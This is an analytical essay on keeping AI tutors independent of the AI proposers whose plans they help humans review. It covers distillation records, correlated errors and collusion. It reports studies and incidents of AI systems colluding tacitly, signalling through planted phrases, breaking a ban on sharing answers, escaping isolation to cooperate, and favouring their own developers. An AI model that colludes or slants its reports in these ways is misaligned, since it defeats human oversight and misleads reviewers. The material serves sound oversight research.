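Distillation between companies became a diplomatic dispute in September 2026. In a joint advisory, *Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. DeepSeek allegedly copied coaching, among other capabilities. The advisory's dates are not entirely reliable, since it lists GPT-5 among the models DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025, but OpenAI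 released GPT-5 that August.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a common, neutral technique and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she had not read the reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

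An auditor doesn't have to decide who is right. The American agencies also describe distillation as a legitimate technique in research, so both governments accept that developers train on other developers' models. In one undisputed case, OLMo 2's makers fine-tuned it on responses from OpenAI's GPT-4o, as Jang and colleagues note.

### Records an auditor should demand

The auditor should ask the developers of both the tutor and the proposer for the same records, because the proposer may have learned from the tutor, or both may have learned from a third model.

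| Record | Link it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Name, version and file hash of the base model, and of any model it came from | A shared starting point |
| Every fine-tuning dataset, with a note of who or what wrote, filtered and ranked it | Distillation or biased selection |
| The models that graded outputs during training, and their instructions | A shared idea of what counts as a good answer |
| The method and settings for each stage of training | Learning from another model's probabilities, or settings that make hidden transfer stronger |
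| Bills and usage logs for other companies' models | Distillation that the other records leave out |

The records should cover earlier teachers as well as the latest one. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait through ten generations of student models, each trained from the same base model. A measure of the trait in the models' internal activity fell sharply in the first student and only slowly after that. If the trend continued, the measure would still be about half the original teacher's level at the thirtieth generation.

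The auditor needs the datasets themselves, because a description of harmless numbers or general questions would not show a hidden trait. Hu and colleagues developed a way to look for one. They leave the model's weights alone and search for a system prompt *s* that makes the data as likely as possible, by minimising the average of

−log *p*(*y* | *x*, *s*),

where *x* is a question in the dataset and *y* is the answer. Their program first finds a string of numbers that works as a prompt, then asks the model to put it into words and keeps the wordings that fit best. On number sequences from animal-loving teachers, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal. The method also worked on some datasets that had not changed the student at all. It has mainly proved itself on traits that came from a short instruction, so it may miss a slant that a proposer acquired over months of training.

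If a developer refuses to hand over its records, the auditor can still compare writing styles. Jang and colleagues replace each word in a model's answers with its part of speech, count recurring patterns of three to five words, and check whether the model's patterns are unusually close to those of one candidate teacher. Their method identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all twelve later-trained models in the family described above. A match is a good reason to question a claim of independence, but the lack of one proves little, because the true teacher may not be among the candidates or its style may be too hard to tell from another's.

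### A tutor trained on the proposer's answers

Suppose the river city buys a tutor from a second company. The company has its own base model but, according to its records, fine-tuned the tutor on 20,000 of the proposer's answers. The purchase removes the first developer's commercial interest and the shared starting weights, but those answers may still have influenced the tutor. Conmy's result suggests that deleting every answer about floodgates wouldn't remove that influence.

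The safest remedy is to go back to the tutor as it was before this fine-tuning and train it on answers from people or an unrelated model. If that version no longer exists, the company can add good answers on the subjects where it suspects a slant. When Conmy added 660 questions about China with answers from a more honest model, the student's denials fell to about 5%. But Conmy knew which habit to correct, while the city may know that the proposer favours automated gates without knowing what else the tutor picked up.

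The proposer's developer may also have introduced errors on purpose. The American agencies advise companies to alter their responses subtly when they suspect distillation, so that the copied data is less useful. If the second company collected its 20,000 answers without permission, some could be deliberately poor, and the tutor might teach them as fact.

### When the independent tutor is too weak

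Distillation is popular because it works. According to the agencies, the Chinese companies used it to shorten development and cut costs. *Imprinting* (2026) found that in all six pairs of models tested, the student acquired both the teacher's skill at a task and its attitude to risk. A developer that avoids training the tutor on the proposer's outputs, so that the tutor doesn't acquire the proposer's preferences, may therefore end up with a less capable tutor. This matters most for concepts that only the proposer has, since a tutor can't teach an idea it doesn't understand.

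Suppose a related tutor understands 90% of the concepts that could expose a flaw in a plan, but leaves out the crucial lesson 30% of the time because it shares the proposer's preference. It therefore teaches that lesson 63% of the time (0.9 × 0.7). An unrelated tutor that never slants its lessons must understand more than 63% of the concepts to do better. If it understands only 40%, the city would be better off with the biased tutor, at least on this measure. A proposer that knew the weaker tutor's gaps could also exploit them, just as it could exploit gaps in a published curriculum.

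A weak tutor is easier to detect than a biased one, though. Before the review, the organisers can give each candidate tutor new problems with known answers, such as predicting the flood peak in a simulated river. If only the proposer knows an idea, they can ask it to explain the idea to the tutor in writing, and let the tutor teach the idea only after solving problems that depend on it. The proposer could still give a one-sided explanation, so the tutor should also look for cases where the idea fails.

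The organisers can then choose the most independent tutor that passes. If only models closely related to the proposer pass, the reviewer should know that before she relies on their lessons. The organisers may also have to delay the plan until an unrelated tutor can follow it.

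## Measuring whether tutor and proposer share mistakes

Training records can suggest why a tutor might repeat the proposer's mistakes, but they don't show how often it does. Suppose the two systems come from different companies and neither has a stake in the flood plan, but both learned hydrology from textbooks that treat each tributary separately. The proposer recommends holding back water on one tributary and overlooks the risk that this will make two flood peaks coincide. The tutor overlooks the same risk, so it never teaches the reviewer the concept that would expose the flaw, and she approves a bad plan even though nobody tried to mislead her.

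Two systems have correlated errors if they make mistakes on the same questions more often than they would by chance. Someone choosing a tutor can measure this by giving the tutor and the proposer the same questions with known answers.

### How often two systems accept the same false claim

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, call it false agreement when two models both accept a false claim. Among claims that are false, let *p*₁ be the share that the proposer accepts and *p*₂ the share that the tutor accepts. Let *r* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently. Then

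false agreement = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If the proposer accepts 10% of false claims and the tutor accepts 5%, the chance term is 0.5%. The square root is about 0.065, so a correlation of 0.3 adds roughly 2 percentage points.

| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Share of the proposer's mistakes that the tutor also makes |
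|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible here) | 5% | 50% |

The last column matters most to the reviewer. At a correlation of 0.3, a tutor that accepts one in twenty false claims overall accepts one in four of the false claims that the proposer gets wrong. Testing only the tutor's accuracy wouldn't reveal this.

### How many independent votes a panel is worth

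The organisers might hope to solve the problem by consulting several models. If *n* models err independently, averaging their votes divides the variance of the error by *n*. If each pair's errors have a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is 1 + (*n* − 1)*r* times larger than that. The panel then carries as much information as a smaller number of independent judges, its effective number of votes:

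*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models read pairs of sentences and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli treated their most common answer as correct. The main test used 1,000 pairs, chosen so that people had largely agreed on a third of them, partly agreed on another third and often disagreed on the rest.

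The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine-model panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Its majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. If the errors had been independent, the majority should have been right about 94% of the time. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the panel's equivalent above 1/0.391, or about 2.6 independent votes.

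All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Many of these pairs were ambiguous. Thirty-six of them came from the third of pairs on which people disagreed most, and on average 35% of the human annotators had given the panel's wrong answer. But ambiguity doesn't explain all of the correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were worth 5.8 votes on the full test.

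Unanimity was also less reliable than it would have been if the models' errors were independent. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9%). With independent errors, about 0.02% of the unanimous answers would have been wrong.

Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often a larger group fails together. Suppose three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two. If the third is wrong only when exactly one of the others is, the three are never all wrong at once. If it is wrong only when both or neither of the others are, all three are wrong a quarter of the time. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, reports a test of 67 models on 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on 17 problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%.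 With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. Organisers who use several tutors should therefore count how often all of them and the proposer fail together.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

This problem may not shrink as models improve. Each model makes fewer mistakes, but the mistakes that remain seem to become more alike.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) sorted 130 models into five groups by their accuracy on multiple-choice tests, then compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Accurate models often agree simply because both are right, so the researchers subtracted the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. They also counted two different wrong answers as disagreement. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes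 were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty is probably not the main reason for this trend.

Goel and colleagues also found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A tutor that shares the proposer's mistakes might therefore overrate the proposer's reasoning.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the wrong options would produce 33%, although some of the excess may be only because one wrong option was especially tempting. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different developers and had different architectures. In one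 case, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two, so a test of shared mistakes can point to a common lineage that developers haven't disclosed.

Most of the models in these studies are now old, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found strongly correlated errors among newer ones. They asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two answers in 400 cases. The models were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes.

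Correlations are also high for forecasts and numerical estimates, both of which a flood plan needs. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

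That figure overstates how much bias the models share, because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). Two forecasters who gave every event a 30% chance would have perfectly correlated errors even if 30% was the best possible forecast. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is stronger evidence of a shared bias.

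*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors when they estimated quantities. At that level, 30 estimates are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Some of the correlation could come from the questions or from mistakes in the answer key.

### Whether mixing model families helps

Buying the tutor from a different developer is the obvious remedy. In four of these studies, researchers compared pairs of models from the same family or developer with pairs from different families or developers.

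| Study | Task | Error correlation, same family or developer | Error correlation, different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen | Answering questions from several standard tests | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Picking the better of two answers (newest models only) | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | Judging whether claims are true | 0.36 | 0.26 |

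The largest drop is in the last row, which covers 15 open models from five families. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers on each model's internal activity to detect whether the model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, and false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

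The benefit was so small because about half of false agreement came from the chance term in the formula, *p*₁*p*₂, which a change of family doesn't reduce unless the new model is also more accurate. Among the three families with more than one model, the correlated part fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims, while the chance part rose from 4.9% to 5.1%.

False agreement varied far more than this between individual pairs of models, from 0.5% to 29%. Choosing a tutor from a different family is therefore a reasonable starting point, but the organisers still need to test each candidate against the actual proposer.

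Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation much further. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open ones. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.9 independent votes, and adding five small ones doubled that to 3.8. But the majority verdict improved only from 90.0% to 91.5% correct, while GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 reached 93.3% on their own.

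The same trade-off applies to a tutor. Suppose again that the proposer accepts 10% of false claims. If a strong tutor accepts 5%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the proposer's, the two would accept the same 4.2% of false claims. If a weak tutor accepts 35%, with a correlation of 0.07, the overlap would be 4.5%. The weak tutor's independence would almost make up for its inaccuracy on this measure, but it would also teach many more mistakes of its own.

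A low average correlation can be misleading too. In a controlled test, Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that models biased towards one answer position often failed together. The average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel of models look more independent, but its majority decisions became less reliable. The organisers should look at which mistakes the tutor and proposer share as well as the average correlation.

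### A check that needs no answer key

Measuring false agreement requires questions with known answers, and these may not exist for the concepts behind a new plan. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check that doesn't need known answers. A tester writes pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, for instance that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both is wrong about one. If two models each accept both claims, they share a mistake, and the tester can tell without knowing which claim is false.

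Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The check then proves a false agreement rate of at least 6%, although the real rate is 10%. It misses the other 4 pairs because at least one model rejects the true claim and so doesn't contradict itself.

For the flood plan, a tester could write the claim "Holding back the northern tributary for six hours would raise the peak at the old bridge" and its negation. If the proposer and the tutor both overlook coinciding peaks, both will reject the claim and accept its negation. Their answers will be wrong but consistent, so the check will miss the mistake. However much unlabelled data the tester collects, they can't distinguish this from two models agreeing on the truth unless they assume something about which claims are true.

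The check's detection rate depends on the models. With the models' yes-or-no answers, it found 71% to 98% of shared mistakes, depending on the dataset, partly because many models tended to say yes to everything. After the researchers corrected for that tendency, it found 30% to 78% on the three harder datasets. A model trained to be consistent would rarely contradict itself, so the check would find almost nothing, however many mistakes the model shared with the proposer. A high score is therefore a good reason to reject a tutor, but a score of zero doesn't show that a tutor can be trusted.

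If the organisers can inspect the models' internals, they can also use them to decide which claims to investigate among those that both models accept. Gorbett and colleagues ranked such claims by the confidence of the less confident model. In the lowest-ranked tenth, 23% of claims were false, compared with 10% of all the claims that both models accepted. This ranking can direct an expert to claims that are more likely to be false, but it won't find mistakes that both models make confidently.

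### From wrong answers to missing lessons

These studies all measure how models answer questions or judge claims, not which topics a model covers when it teaches. A tutor might correctly answer a question about coinciding peaks but leave the subject out of a four-lesson course.

The closest evidence on omissions comes from studies of how models criticise research. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared four models from Google and OpenAI with biomedical experts on 24 papers about a virus that may cause breast cancer. On questions about method, the models tended to leave out the same things, such as whether the sample was large enough. Experts reading the same paper focused on different aspects, so their answers complemented one another. The researchers recorded 64 to 68 omissions for each model, but the experts also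 missed many points, including 51 to 62 that each model drew correctly from the papers.

*Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) measures the overlap between two lists of points, in this case the problems raised in two reviews of the same paper, by counting the problems that appear in both and dividing by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, a machine-learning conference, average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 edition to 21.3% for 2027. Two reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. Unflagged reviews also became more alike, so detected AI use doesn't explain the whole rise.

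Overlap between courses doesn't show what both leave out, though. Two four-lesson courses drawn from twelve concepts could have no lesson in common and still omit the same four concepts. To measure shared omissions, the organisers need a reference list of what a course could have covered.

People and models should both contribute to that list. *PRISM* (2026) describes a case in which four human reviewers together found 14 valid flaws in a paper and an AI reviewer found 14, with almost no overlap. Asking more models may add less. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (Yang, Wenger and So, 2026) measured what share of people's responses to creative tasks models came close to matching. Adding models raised that share by less and less, and the responses they missed were disproportionately the unusual ones. The study used small models and creative tasks, so the results might differ for a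 list of hydrological concepts.

With a reference list, the organisers could adapt the false-agreement formula to teaching. They could simulate 200 rivers, each with a hazard that one listed concept reveals, and ask the proposer to plan flood defences for each. The tutor would see the same description of each river, but not the plan, and write a course of fixed length. In the formula, *p*₁ would be the share of plans that fail to avoid the hazard, and *p*₂ the share of courses that omit the concept revealing it.

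Suppose that, across 200 rivers, 40 plans are flawed and 60 courses omit the crucial concept. If these failures were independent, both would be expected on 12 rivers. If both occur on 24, the correlation is 0.33, and the tutor has omitted the concept for 60% of the flawed plans but only 22.5% of the sound ones. Another tutor might omit the crucial concept on 80 rivers, independently of the proposer's flaws. Both failures would then be expected on only 16 rivers, so this tutor would protect the reviewer better even though it omits the concept more often.

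The organisers should also quiz the tutor on each crucial concept it omitted. If it answers well, it only failed to select the concept, and a compulsory lesson would solve the problem. If it answers badly, someone else has to write the lesson. If the organisers draw lessons at random from a list the tutor wrote, they should run the same test on the list.

This test needs many rivers. With only 40 flawed plans, the 60% could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 75%. A proposer that fell into the hazard 5% of the time would need 800 rivers to produce 40 flawed plans. The test also can't score the omission of a concept that isn't on the reference list. In that case, the organisers could still run the simulation, watch the plan fail and check whether someone who took the tutor's course had predicted the failure.

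## Whether separated systems would collude anyway

In the simulated rivers, a tutor may omit the concepts that would expose the proposer's flaws, even though it has shown in a quiz that it understands them. The two systems may have agreed on the omissions by exchanging messages, or each may have predicted what the other would do. They may also have similar values and so play down the same risks without coordinating.

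The reviewer gets the same incomplete course in every case, but the remedies differ. Cutting off contact ends an agreement made through messages, but it may not stop collusion between two systems that can predict each other, and it does nothing about similar values.

### Telling coordination from habit

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) distinguishes overt coordination, in which sellers reach an agreement through messages, from tacit collusion, in which they signal their intentions through their behaviour and never discuss them. A tutor and a proposer that can't see each other's work would have even less information than sellers colluding tacitly. To collude, they would both have to pick the same focal point, a choice that stands out to each of them.

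*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) explains focal points with a game. Two players who can't communicate each pick a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if they match. Random picks would match 1% of the time, but people do better because many choose 1, 50 or 100. In a plan review, the focal point would be a flaw. The proposer would submit a plan with a flaw in a topic it expects the tutor to skip, and the tutor would skip the topic where it expects the flaw to be.

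Two systems can also give the same answer out of habit. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) separated habit from coordination by giving people and 16 language models open-ended tasks, such as naming a city. Some just had to give a valid answer, some were rewarded for matching another player, and some were rewarded for giving a different answer. When matching was rewarded, two copies of a model agreed 72% of the time and two people 31%. When differing was rewarded, the copies still agreed 27% of the time and the people 4%. Even with nothing to gain from matching or differing, every model agreed with its own copy more often than people agreed with one another.

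The organisers could use the same design on a tutor. Suppose the tutor leaves out the lesson on coinciding peaks in 40% of courses when its reward doesn't depend on the plan, and in 60% when it is rewarded if a flawed plan passes. The 40% would be due to habit or ignorance, and the extra 20 points to the incentive. The organisers could then test whether those 20 points depend on contact with the proposer, or on which proposer the tutor expects.

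| Why the tutor omits the lesson | If the organisers block all contact | If the tutor expects a different proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement through messages | The omission stops | The omission stops unless the new proposer joins in |
| Each system predicts the other | The omission continues | The tutor omits whatever would help the new proposer |
| Similar values | The omission continues | The omission continues |

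The last column is the least reliable part of this test. When Ballestero and colleagues told models they were playing an identical copy or "another person", the models' written reasoning changed a lot but their answers hardly changed.

The 27% figure is a problem even for a tutor with good intentions. The tutor has to think of what the proposer overlooked, and a copy of the proposer is bad at that. The models did better when they wrote a long list of answers and then picked one at random, which is another reason for the organisers to draw lessons by lot.

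### Drexler's conditions

Eric Drexler argues in his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, that designers can make collusion fail. He wants to divide large tasks among AI systems with separate roles. Some would compete to propose plans, others would compete to point out problems to the people choosing a plan, and others would carry out the plan or oversee the work. A common objection is that very capable systems would collude and act as one. In response, Drexler lists conditions that help collusion and says their opposites disrupt it.

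| Helps collusion | Disrupts collusion | One tutor and one proposer |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Bad: two is the minimum |
| Partial collusion is enough | One refusal ruins it | Mixed: either can ruin it, but there is nobody else to do so |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals | Often bad: they may share a lineage or a developer |
| Free communication | Few, controlled channels | Good if the organisers blind the tutor or lock the lessons early |
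| Repeated decisions that each can observe | Single decisions that are hard to observe | Good for one review, bad if the same pair works together for years |
| Both know all this, and know that the other knows | They lack shared knowledge of the situation | Bad if the procedure and both systems' names are public |

Two is the smallest number of systems that can collude, and the teaching and proposing systems are often similar. The organisers cannot fix either problem by changing the procedure, but they have more control over how much the systems communicate and how often they interact.

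Blinding and early locking both limit what the proposer can communicate to the tutor. Without them, the proposer could put an unusual phrase in its plan, and if the reviewer repeated the phrase in a question, the tutor might recognise it as a signal. An intermediary that rewrites the question would probably remove the phrase, and a tutor that finished its lessons before the plan existed could not receive it.

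If the same two systems are paired repeatedly, they can trade favours. For example, the tutor might lose 1 point of reward by leaving out a crucial lesson, and the proposer could return the favour at the next review with a plan worth 3 points to the tutor. The tutor would expect to gain from this trade if it estimates the chance of a returned favour at more than one in three. If the organisers instead choose the next proposer at random from ten unrelated systems, the chance of meeting the same one falls to 10%. They can also reset both systems before each review and show neither of them the other's work or the verdict, so that neither can tell whether the other cooperated.

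Experiments with automated sellers support the point about repetition. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language models set prices repeatedly while observing one another. Two models instructed to value future profits settled about 22% above the competitive price, but models focused only on current profits priced competitively. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes similar experiments in which models charged more than the competitive price even though nobody told them to collude. Their prices were higher when the prompt stressed long-run profit than when it pointed out that lower prices can increase sales. An instruction such as "maintain good long-term relations with everyone involved" could have a similar effect on a tutor, so the organisers should be careful with it.

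### When more tutors help

Experiments conflict on whether larger groups collude less, so adding tutors to a pair may not reduce collusion. In the pricing study, three patient sellers charged 36% above the competitive price, more than two sellers did, but the excess fell to 11% with four sellers and 3% with five. A study of a forbidden quiz strategy found the opposite.

Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, gave copies of a language model the same four-question quiz. Each copy had private notes with two of the answers, which the researchers had made up so that no model could already know them. The rules forbade sharing answers. All the copies could edit a public wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy could read a page only by typing its exact title. Nobody told the copies who else was playing. The researchers measured how often a copy that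 lacked an answer found it on another copy's page and used it. Across five models, this rate rose from 17% with 2 copies to 56% with 128.

The reason is that a copy needs only one helper. If each copy with the answer has a probability *π* of posting it under the title that the searcher tries, and there are *h* such copies, the searcher finds it with probability

1 − (1 − *π*)^*h*.

With *π* = 20%, this gives 20% for one helper and 83% for eight. Tan and colleagues used a fuller version of this calculation, based only on how copies behave in pairs. It predicted the rate for groups of up to 16 to within about 2 percentage points. Sellers are in the opposite position, because any one of them can end a high price by undercutting the rest. This is Drexler's condition about refusals, and it determines whether larger numbers help or hurt.

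An online commenter on Drexler's argument raised a human example from *The Dictator's Handbook*, by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith. Dictators purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a plotter in a large circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. The coup can succeed even if only part of the circle colludes.

In plan reviews, the benefit of several tutors depends largely on who chooses the reviewer's courses. Suppose five tutors each leave out the crucial lesson 80% of the time. If the reviewer takes all five courses, one that includes the lesson is enough to expose the flaw. All five would leave it out only 33% of the time (0.8⁵) if their omissions were independent. Correlated omissions would raise that figure towards 80%, so five tutors from one model family could be little better than one. If someone who wants the plan approved chooses which course she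 takes, extra tutors only give that person more courses to choose from.

The tutors also shouldn't see one another's courses. In the largest groups, most models colluded more than their behaviour in pairs predicted, partly because some copies imitated what they read. When Tan and colleagues showed pairs of Google's Gemma a page of other copies' answers from a 64-copy game, the rate at which they posted their own answers rose from 20% to 63%. A tutor that sees four courses without a lesson on software failure might similarly leave that lesson out of its own.

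### How far a different lineage helps

The wiki game also shows why similarity matters. To meet, two copies had to think of the same title. If *p*(*t*) is the share of one model's titles that are *t*, and *q*(*t*) is the other model's share, the probability that they choose the same title is

Σ *p*(*t*) *q*(*t*),

added up over all titles. For two copies of Gemma 3 27B this was 0.64, and for two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B it was 0.30. For one of each it was only 0.054, because Gemma usually wrote "Construction Employment Share" after the state's name and Qwen usually wrote "construction occupation share". All 11 mixed groups colluded less than the average of the corresponding single-model groups, weighted by each model's share of the mix.

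Similarity also helped in other studies. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family coordinated better, and Ballestero and colleagues got weaker results when they paired different models. In the pricing study, a language model and a simpler learning program never reached sustained collusion in 1,000 rounds. Drexler accepts that copies are a special case. He says designers must sometimes treat several copies as a single source of information, because copies may give answers that support one another even when asked different questions.

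Telling systems not to collude also helps, but not reliably. With 16 copies, the ban on sharing reduced collusion in only 8 of the 14 models that Tan and colleagues tested, and Gemma still colluded 73% of the time. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 never colluded under the ban. Without the ban, they settled on a single title and colluded 55% of the time, so they were able to coordinate and refrained because of the rule. An organiser who relies on such a rule therefore has to trust the tutor to obey it.

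### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, rejected Drexler's reasoning in a 2022 exchange. He asked readers to imagine twenty systems much smarter than people, all of which would do better by cooperating than by turning on one another. He argued that anyone who expects to set them against one another assumes they won't find a strategy the designer missed. In one strategy he sketched, each system simulates a range of systems it might be facing and cooperates if it expects enough cooperation in return. This requires no messages or shared history, so blocking channels and avoiding repeated interactions wouldn't prevent it. He thought people couldn't join the arrangement because they can't model the systems well enough.

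Drexler replied that he was claiming only that some arrangements of AI systems resist collusion. Examples of arrangements that fail don't refute this. To dismiss every arrangement, he said, a critic would need something like a theorem with explicit assumptions. He also pointed out that a system can perform a task at a superhuman level without being an agent with its own goals.

Yudkowsky didn't think a formal proof was likely on either side. He accepted that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how they would protect anyone from stronger systems built soon afterwards. Drexler answered that the weaker systems could still excel at limited tasks such as engineering design and strategic planning, and could help people build defences in advance.

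For the flood plan, Yudkowsky's concession is reassuring, since teaching ordinary hydrology doesn't require a system much smarter than people. It is less reassuring for plans whose concepts only the most capable systems understand, because a tutor too weak to coordinate with the proposer may also be too weak to teach those concepts.

Another researcher found Drexler's case convincing for large, carefully designed ensembles, but agreed with Yudkowsky that in an unconstrained two-player game the probability of collusion would approach 1 as the systems became superintelligent. A single tutor and a single proposer with free contact closely fit that description. Blinding, early locking and single reviews add constraints but leave the number of players at two.

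The same researcher prefers to give AI systems jobs where their cleverness affects how fast a computation finishes but not whether its answer is correct. The city could partly follow this advice by running the proposer's plan through an ordinary flood simulator. The two AI systems could not change the simulator's result by colluding, although the proposer could still exploit hazards that the simulator doesn't model.

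### Ability, willingness and goals

Until recently, critics of Yudkowsky's view could point out that language models were poor at coordinating with unfamiliar partners. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models struggled even in very simple settings, largely because they reasoned badly about what their partners believed.

Newer models have since done better. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write programs that play cooperative games with unfamiliar partners. Each agent could test its program only with copies of itself, and the researchers then paired programs from separate runs. In a nine-card version of Yokai, a cooperative memory game, programs from a standard training method scored 7.5 with copies of themselves but only 1.6 with one another. Programs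 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 and 7.3. Programs from different model families also worked well together. The agents could revise their programs after each test, whereas those in the earlier study had one attempt, so better models may not explain the whole improvement.

The researchers had asked these agents to coordinate. Tan and colleagues' game gives a better idea of what models do unasked, and in that game more capable models did not collude more. Together, the two results suggest that a different lineage protects a review from accidental matches, such as two systems happening to think of the same title. It may not protect against capable systems that have a reason to coordinate.

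Yudkowsky assumes that separated systems would collude. He concedes that if two systems had exactly opposite goals, at least one of them might refuse to cooperate, but he doubts that developers can control a model's goals well enough to arrange this. A developer can easily reverse a reward so that one model gains whenever the other loses, but training doesn't guarantee that the models will value exactly what it rewarded. Unless their goals are opposed in every respect, they can usually find something they both want more than beating each other.

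Drexler's argument also assumes that a critic rewarded for finding flaws actually has that goal. A critic that secretly shares the proposer's wider aims won't disrupt collusion just because its assigned role is to find flaws.

AIs may cooperate even when they gain nothing from it. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that training agents on coding projects too large for any one of them teaches them to help one another, and that this habit will be hard to confine to the jobs where people want it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an incident in which about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a shared message board and cooperated, some at the risk of failing their own tasks. An organiser therefore can't rule out collusion just by showing that the tutor has nothing to gain from it.

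### A shared tilt without any coordination

Of Drexler's disrupting conditions, only differences in the systems' histories and goals remove a preference that the tutor and proposer share from the start. Favour towards a developer is the easiest such preference to measure. Betley and colleagues found it in estimates and advice, and it also appears in code. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (2026) measured how much more often models from a company with its own software services chose those services than other models did. The table gives the difference in percentage points, first for single replies and then for agents carrying out longer tasks.

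| Model | Developer | Single replies | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | +18.8 | +39.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | −4.5 | +16.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | +0.5 | +6.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | OpenAI | +7.9 | +18.2 |
| Nova Pro | Amazon | +12.2 | +30.8 |

All five models favoured their own company more strongly as agents than in single replies. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 would have looked almost neutral, or better, in a test of single replies alone, so the organisers should test a tutor on whole courses as well as on separate questions.

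Models that judge other models' answers show a similar but less consistent pattern. In *League of LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's models scored their own family's answers 79.9 on average and other families' answers 70.9, though some of that gap may reflect better answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) controlled for quality and still found that GPT and Claude judges favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared Gemini and Claude as judges of other models' personality traits and found only small effects, concentrated in particular traits.

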